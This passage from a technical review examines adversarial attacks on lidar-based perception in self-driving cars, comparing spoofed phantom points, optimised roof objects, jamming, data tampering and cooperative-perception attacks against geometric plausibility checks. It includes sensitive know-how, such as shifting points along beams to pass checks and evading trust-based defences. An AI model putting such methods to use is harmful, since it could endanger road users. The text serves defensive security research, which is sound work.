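Chen, Gong and Röning (2024), in *Filling Missing Values Matters for Range Image-Based Point Cloud Segmentation*, went further and approximately reversed the correction in SemanticKITTI. They estimate the vehicle's motion from the two previous scans and assume that it continued unchanged. The azimuth θ of a point shows what fraction a = θ/360° of the turn had passed when the lidar measured it. They then compute

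p* = R(a)⁻¹ · (p − a · v),

where p is the corrected point, v is the vehicle's movement during a full turn, and R(a) is its rotation up to that moment.

The result is good enough to fill most of the holes in a range image, but it is less suitable for detecting small shifts. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1% at 20 metres per second, a point late in the rotation is off by up to 2 cm, which is two-thirds of an azimuth step for an object 10 metres to the side. Both methods of recovering the laser numbers also depend on the order of the list. An attacker who shuffles the points or appends new ones would disrupt the numbering, though a checker might notice this.

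### Merged scans and other scan patterns

Many detectors combine several scans to get a denser cloud. *Bi-LRFusion* (2023) merges ten scans for nuScenes, another driving dataset. Several points can then lie on nearly the same line from the sensor, and a car that drives past an object can collect points from more than one side of it. Even a stationary lidar fills the gaps between its columns over ten rotations, as the VLP-32C manual shows.

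If each point keeps its timestamp, as in the method that Hu and colleagues use, a checker can separate the merged scans again and test them individually. It can also compare the scans with each other. If an attacker places a point in empty air in one of ten scans, but beams in the other nine pass through that spot and hit a wall behind it, nothing solid can have stayed there. This test doesn't work for moving objects, which may have been there for only one scan.

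A checker can verify less when a point cloud doesn't record when each point was measured. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) builds dense scenes by combining many scans, removing moving objects from all but the current scan and thinning the result on a grid of 16 cm cubes. No one can assign a point in such a cloud to a beam. A checker can still test whether a point lies on a plausible surface and whether the lidar could have seen it from anywhere along the vehicle's route. The same applies to clouds from several lidars, unless each point records which sensor measured it.

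Some lidars have no regular grid. The lasers of the VLP-32C are 1/3° apart near the horizontal but more than 9° apart at the bottom, and some point up to 4.2° to one side of the centre line. A checker who has the manufacturer's table of angles can easily account for this. Solid-state lidars, which have no spinning head, usually cover only part of the surroundings, and some trace a different pattern in every frame. When the pattern changes, a checker can tell little from a point's direction without the exact time of its pulse. The scan must still fit the sensor's field of view and maximum number of points per frame, and solid surfaces must still hide what is behind them.

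### After the network's own preprocessing

Networks often preprocess a scan, and the result may fail the beam check even if nobody attacked the scan. SECOND, for example, averages the points in each voxel, and these averages generally lie between beams. A checker therefore has to test the cloud before the averaging. If only the voxels remain, a checker that knows the sensor's position can still run a coarse visibility test. Hu and colleagues draw a line from the sensor to every point and mark the voxels along it as free, the last one as occupied, and voxels that no line reaches as unknown. An occupied voxel deep behind a solid wall would then be suspicious, but the test would miss a 5 cm shift within a voxel.

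Randomly dropping points does less harm to the check, because every remaining point still lies on its beam and no beam gains a second one. However, empty cells are no longer informative, since the attacker, the surface or the resampling may have caused a missing point. Upsampling does more harm, because networks such as PU-Net create points between the beams.

Range-image networks restore part of the geometry because each cell stores only one distance. In the projection by Triess and colleagues, the nearest point in a cell overwrites the others, so a point added in front of a wall replaces the wall's point in that cell, and a point added behind the wall is dropped. Chen and colleagues also fill empty cells by copying the nearest distance from the neighbouring cells. Each copy lies on a real beam and passes the geometric check, though the lidar never measured it.

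## Which digital attacks survive the lidar's geometry

A digital attack on a lidar scan could also happen on a road only if it passes three tests:

- Possible scan: every point lies on one of the sensor's beams, no beam has more points than the sensor can report, and nothing appears behind a solid surface.
- Feasible cause: an attacker could make an object or a light signal that produces this scan.
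- Lasting effect: the network keeps making the error while the distance and the viewing angle change from frame to frame.

A cloud can pass the possible-scan test and fail the other two. Suppose an attack moves each point on the back of a car 10 cm in or out along its beam. Every beam still has one point, so the scan is possible. To produce it, someone would have to cover the car with bumps and hollows, one exactly where each beam lands. If the lidar approaches at 12 metres per second, the distance shrinks from 20 to 18.8 metres between two frames, and the sideways gap between beams shrinks from 6.0 to 5.7 cm. The fifteenth beam from the centre then lands 5 cm closer to the centre, almost a whole gap away from the bump or hollow made for it.

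An attack that fails the possible-scan test may still be harmful, because a possible scan close to the altered cloud might also fool the network. To check, a researcher could move every altered point onto the nearest beam, keep one point per beam and run the network again. The detection attacks in LiDAR-SHIELD do not include this step, although Gkillas and colleagues say these attacks should preserve the scene's geometric plausibility.

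In the table, G marks a verdict that follows from geometry and E one that rests on experiments.

| Change | Possible scan | Feasible cause | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shifts of all points | No, except by chance (G) | No (G) | No (G) |
| Shifts along the beam | Yes (G) | Smooth shapes: yes (E). Separate relief for each beam: no (G) | Smooth shapes: yes, over short distances (E). Separate relief: no (G) |
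| Scattered additions | Yes, if each point lies on a beam and replaces any point already there (G) | Not shown for points all around the car | Untested |
| Compact additions | Yes, on the same condition (G) | Yes, with ordinary objects (E) | Yes, in a driving test (E) |
| Additions limited to a few beams | Yes, on the same condition (G) | Yes on an older lidar, mostly no on newer ones (E) | About 1.5 seconds, in recorded scans (E) |
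| Scattered deletions | Yes (G) | Not with an object (G) | Not with an object (G) |
| Deletion of a connected region | Yes (G) | Partly: jamming removes the points but leaves noise (E) | Unclear |

### Shifts along the beam

An attacker who must keep each point on its lidar beam can move it in only one dimension instead of three. If the most harmful direction for each point is random relative to its beam, moving every point a small distance along its beam would raise the loss by about half as much as moving every point the same distance in its most harmful direction.

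Some detectors may be vulnerable even to this restricted attack. PointPillars is sensitive to a point's horizontal offset within its pillar. The beams that reach other vehicles are nearly horizontal, so for a car straight ahead, shifting a point along its beam can change its forward offset about as much as a free shift of the same length. An attacker with access to the data could probably keep much of the attack's effect by moving points only along their beams, though no one could build the surface this would require.

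The closest published test is the segmentation attack in LiDAR-SHIELD, which changes values in a range image but keeps the beam directions fixed. Its white-box version lowered LENet's mIoU by 15 to 30 percentage points. If each altered value is a distance, the attack only moves points along their beams. But many range-image networks also receive each point's coordinates and intensity, and an attack that changes these inputs separately creates cells whose coordinates don't match their distance.

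Tang and colleagues suggest that attacks on a few points are more physically realizable than attacks on many. But for a lidar, the number of points changed is a poor guide to whether an attack is realizable. Moving one point 5 cm to the side of its beam can make a scan physically impossible, while denting a car door moves hundreds of points and still produces an ordinary scan. Their attack moves only about 34 points on PointNet, but it moves them in any direction and starts from clouds that no single scan could contain.

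### Phantom points from a light signal

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false points a light signal could create in a real sensor before they computed any attack. On a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar with 16 lasers, they could create about 100 false points within a horizontal angle of 8°, about 60 of them reliably. At 5 metres, 8° covers a width of 70 cm, while a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 20°.

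With these limits, simple attacks failed against Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Cao and colleagues added recorded phantom points to real scans, first unchanged and then in 100 different directions. They also tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these tests.

They then used Apollo's network to choose the arrangement. The search could rotate a recorded pattern around the car, slide it nearer or farther, and stretch its height, so it adjusted three numbers instead of the 180 coordinates of 60 free points. The loss was noisy over small changes and nearly flat over large ones, so a gradient search from one starting position usually got stuck. An attack succeeded if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. Searching from one position succeeded 18.9% of the time, averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and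 60 points. Starting from many positions raised the average to 43.3%, with a success rate of about 75% for 60 points.

Sixty points are enough, though a real car at this distance can have a thousand, because Apollo added many of the missing points by counting nearby road points as part of the phantom. It sorts the scan into a grid seen from above, which discards much of the information about height. One phantom with 20 injected points became an obstacle of 283 points.

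Strictly speaking, a lidar could not have produced the altered scans. Cao and colleagues added the phantom points without deleting the points these would have replaced. This probably mattered little in the 283-point example, because 20 phantom points could have replaced at most 20 of the other 263. A larger problem is that the phantom points came from a lidar with 16 lasers and the street scans from one with 64. Sliding the pattern and stretching its height also change the points' elevations, so the points may not lie on either sensor's beams.

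To test whether the effect lasted, Cao and colleagues took the successful attacks and added the same points to the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving. With 60 points, the attacks kept working in more than 75% of these frames on average. About a quarter of the attacks had already failed in the first frame, so the rate over all attempts would be closer to 56%. The points apparently stayed in the same place relative to the car, so the phantom moved ahead of it at the same speed. The test does not show what would happen with a signal from a fixed position beside the road.

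A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* raised the number of reliable points on the same type of lidar to 200, and its attack did not need access to the detector's parameters. That is about twice as many points as an HDL-64 would record on the back of a car 40 metres away.

Both limits apply to one older sensor. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine lidars from two generations and criticised earlier work for relying on the VLP-16 and assuming attacker abilities that nobody had measured. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, known as a fingerprint. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, these features were effective against the injection of false objects. The early success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well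 phantom attacks would work on current sensors. In the same tests, an attacker's signals could still hide real objects from lidars of both generations.

### What a removal attack leaves behind

In one series of tests on newer lidars, a light signal removed more than 72% of the points in an area 10 metres square. A digital deletion leaves the cells of the removed points empty, whereas jamming, which overwhelms the sensor with light, replaces the real points with false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore describes the result of jamming as nearly random noise.

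A jammed scan is physically possible, since a sensor recorded it. But experiments that delete a region and leave it empty do not measure how jamming would affect a network, because jamming fills the region with false points. The network might be unaffected by these points, or it might report obstacles that do not exist. The paper adds that the false points look like genuine ones, so a filter cannot simply remove them and restore the scene. A filter might still detect that the region contains no continuous surfaces.

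Scattered deletions are much harder to produce with an object. To remove 32 chosen points from a coat, as in the example by Wicker and Kwiatkowska, an attacker would need 32 patches that reflect almost no light, each in the path of one beam. These patches would line up with the beams for about one frame, like the bumps on the car. An obstacle in front of the coat would hide a whole region, but the lidar would normally record the obstacle instead.

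### Shapes computed through a simulated lidar

The surest way to obtain a possible scan is to change an object and let a simulated lidar compute the points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, placed a computer model of a box in a recorded street scan and changed its shape until Apollo no longer detected it. For each beam i, the simulator keeps the distance

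r_i = min( b_i, s_i ),

where b_i is the distance in the original scan and s_i is the distance at which the beam would hit the object. If the beam misses, s_i is infinite. The minimum guarantees one point per beam and hides whatever lies behind the object.

The gradient of the loss passes through s_i to the shape. The object consists of flat triangles. If a triangle lies in the plane n · p = c, with n its unit normal pointing away from the sensor, a beam in direction u hits it at the distance

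s = c / (n · u).

Pushing the triangle back by 1 cm raises c by 1 cm, which increases the measured distance by 1 cm if the triangle faces the beam squarely, or by 2 cm if it is tilted by 60°. Several beams usually hit the same triangle, so the attacker can no longer choose each distance separately. A penalty on uneven changes keeps the surface smooth. The gradient is less useful at the object's outline, because whether a beam hits or misses is a step function, like neighbourhood membership in PointNet++.

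Cao and colleagues tried to hide objects of two sizes in 45 combinations of position and orientation. They compared the gradient method with an evolutionary search, which keeps the best of many random variations and needs no gradients.

| Method | 50 cm object | 75 cm object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 71% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 62% | 36% |

The larger object is harder to hide, presumably because more than twice as many beams hit it. Objects farther away should be easier to hide because fewer beams hit them. A 50 cm square facing an HDL-64 gets about 140 points at 10 metres but only nine at 40 metres, where a detector might miss even an ordinary box.

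To make the effect last, they optimised a single shape over several positions and orientations at once. It stayed hidden in 96 of 100 trials when they moved it to new positions up to 50 cm away, and in 91 of 100 at 50 to 100 cm. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 1.2 metres between frames, which is farther than any of the tested distances.

They then printed such a shape at full size, put it on a road and drove past it with a real lidar. Apollo did not detect it in any of 36 frames, but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18. No other shape-optimising study discussed here gives figures for a full-size object recorded by a real lidar, and this object passed all three tests for at least a few seconds. But the evidence is limited to 54 frames and one detection system, which also missed the plain box a third of the time.

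### An object on a car's roof

A car is harder to hide than a small obstacle because it has far more points. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) left the car unchanged and optimised the shape of an object on its roof. They started from a rounded shape up to 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high, and looked for one shape that would work on every car in KITTI. They simulated the lidar using the beam pattern of the HDL-64. The comparison below gives the share of cars hidden by objects found with an evolutionary search, which they used because some detectors do not pass gradients back to the points.

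| Detector | Success |
|---|---|
| PIXOR, marks occupied voxels | 77.3% |
| PIXOR, records the density of points | 80.9% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

Tu and colleagues count a car as hidden if the detector found it before the attack but afterwards returns no box whose IoU with the car, measured from above, exceeds 0.7. A box in roughly the right place could fall below this threshold, so the detector may still have detected some of the "hidden" cars.

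PointRCNN treats every point as a possible centre for a box. A nearby car therefore produces many candidate boxes, which the attack has to suppress all at once, and it almost never succeeded close to the sensor. With the density version of PIXOR, however, nearby cars were the easiest to hide. A shape that works at one distance may thus fail at another, and the distances at which it fails depend on the detector.

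The angle of the highest beam also limits how much of a roof object the sensor records at a given distance. The HDL-64's highest beam points about 2° upwards. If the sensor is 1.7 metres above the road, that beam reaches a height of 2.05 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 3.1 metres at 40 metres. If a one-metre object sits on a roof 1.5 metres high, its upper half would be above the beams at 10 metres, but the whole object would be visible at 40.

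Tu and colleagues did not print the object. Their simulation adds the object's points to the scan but breaks the visibility rule by keeping the background points behind them. The background is usually some distance behind the car, so these extra points probably have little effect on the car's box.

Ordinary cargo also caused errors. In a further test on PIXOR, Tu and colleagues put models of six everyday objects on the roof, then optimised each one by moving the corners of its mesh by at most 3 cm.

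| Object | Cars hidden, original object | Cars hidden, optimised object |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The small changes in shape may not explain all of the improvement. The search could also turn the object to any angle and move it 10 cm, and the 3 cm shape changes are not much larger than a lidar's measurement noise. Comparing the result with a search over only angle and position would show how much the shape contributed.

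The narrow range of possible attacks also helps the defender. When Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR on cars with random shapes on their roofs, a newly optimised object hid 14.4% of cars, down from 77.3%. PIXOR's precision on ordinary scans did not fall.

### A newer comparison with a plain sphere

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the roof experiment on five detectors and found much smaller effects. It also tested an unoptimised sphere on the roof as a control. The table shows the share of 3D mAP each detector lost on KITTI.

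| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Method of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 30.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.2% |

On PointPillars and SECOND, the sphere alone does more than half as much damage as the best object in the table. On PV-RCNN, the older method's object does less damage than the sphere it started from, so the search evidently failed.

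When results were measured from above, as in the original study, the older method lowered PointPillars' mAP by only 12.2%, which is hard to reconcile with 57.5% of cars being hidden. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because the mAP covers every car in a scan and cars without an object on the roof would dilute the effect. The two studies also used different search methods for PointPillars.

Cheng and colleagues then put their objects into the CARLA driving simulator, whose lidar scans the car and the object together. When the car cut in ahead of the lidar, PointPillars' mAP was 0.61 with no object on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 to 0.36 with their optimised objects. With added measurement noise, the values were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.17 to 0.19. Noise oddly improved detection when there was no object, so the exact figures may reflect the simulation more than real traffic. In both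 cases, the optimised objects lowered mAP more than the sphere did.

They also printed an object and tested it with a small car and a real lidar. They report that the attack worked but give no success rate. Their evaluation sets every point's intensity to zero, so it doesn't test how a real object's material would affect a detector that uses intensity.

### Ordinary objects in chosen places

The roof attacks need a specially made or at least carefully adjusted shape. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues optimised only position, searching for the smallest set of places around a car where added points, in any arrangement, would make the detector miss it. These places tended to be near the car's edges, where extra points distort its outline.

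The search did not account for the lidar's beams. It inserted random clusters of points, sometimes just a single point, and left the rest of the scan unchanged. On public data, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. In a physical test with two ordinary objects placed near the computed positions, it hid the car 88.5% of the time, even as the vehicle carrying the lidar drove forward.

Adding the beam rules therefore reduced the attack's success rate by at most a few percentage points, although the two tests used different scenes and are not strictly comparable. The attack probably survives because it only needs an object that reflects a few beams near the right place. Zhu and colleagues found that the object's size and small errors in its position made little difference. An attack that needs particular points at exact coordinates cannot tolerate such errors.

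### From altered points to a printed object

Before an attack on a stored cloud can be tested as a physical object, someone has to reconstruct a surface from the altered points, print it and scan the print. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, 19.7% of the objects still fooled PointNet after reconstruction. Fifteen of these were printed and scanned, and 11 still fooled it. If those 15 were typical, about 14% of all objects would get through both stages. Most of the loss came from reconstruction, which smooths the surface and produces new points that do not lie where the altered ones did.

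This suggests that optimising a mesh from the start, as in the studies of printed and roof objects, has the advantage that the attack never depends on points the surface cannot reproduce. But an object that still fools the network after printing may fail on a road. At 20 metres, an HDL-64 places its points 6 cm apart horizontally and about 12 cm apart vertically, so it can miss fine relief that a close scan of a small print would record.

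### Attackers who change the data

An attacker who can edit the data inside the vehicle doesn't need a physical way to produce the changes. They can recompute the changes for every frame, so the effect can last as long as the access does. The edited scan doesn't have to be one the lidar could have produced, unless the receiving software checks for that.

A beam check would catch the free shifts and appended points in LiDAR-SHIELD if the software still has the raw scan or can undo the motion correction. It would not stop an attacker who plans for it, because that attacker can still change distances along the beams. In a KITTI scan of 120,000 points, this leaves 120,000 distances to control instead of 360,000 coordinates. A check that compares successive frames would be harder to pass, because the false surfaces would also have to move consistently.

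Some attacks don't change the raw lidar scan. In 2021, researchers showed that small errors in a car's recorded trajectory could make detectors miss objects or misplace them. Motion correction uses the trajectory to move every point, so a false trajectory distorts the point cloud. A beam check on the raw scan would find nothing wrong. Nor would a check on the corrected cloud, if undoing the correction relied on the same false trajectory, because that would recover the genuine beams.

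In cooperative perception, a car combines its own view with messages from other vehicles to detect objects it cannot see itself. This exposes it to another kind of false data. The messages often contain bird's-eye-view feature maps computed by a neural network instead of raw points, so the receiver cannot check whether the data fits the geometry of the lidar's beams.

In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) attack a cooperative perception system through one dishonest participant. The false message matches the receiver's own observations wherever those are reliable. It changes the features mainly where the receiver sees little, which is also where an honest message is most useful. The attacker computes the changes on substitute networks, without access to the receiver's network or its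 outputs, and needs less than 56 milliseconds per message.

The attack got past ROBOSAC and FLD, two defences that check for agreement between vehicles, in close to 100% of cases. Lin and colleagues then built a stricter check, STTrust, which tracks objects over time and keeps a record of each sender's trustworthiness. An object that suddenly appears, jumps or vanishes counts against its sender. STTrust detected more than 90% of these attacks. The attack is designed to look consistent with the receiver's view at a given moment, so an attacker who also made the false objects move smoothly might evade STTrust more often.
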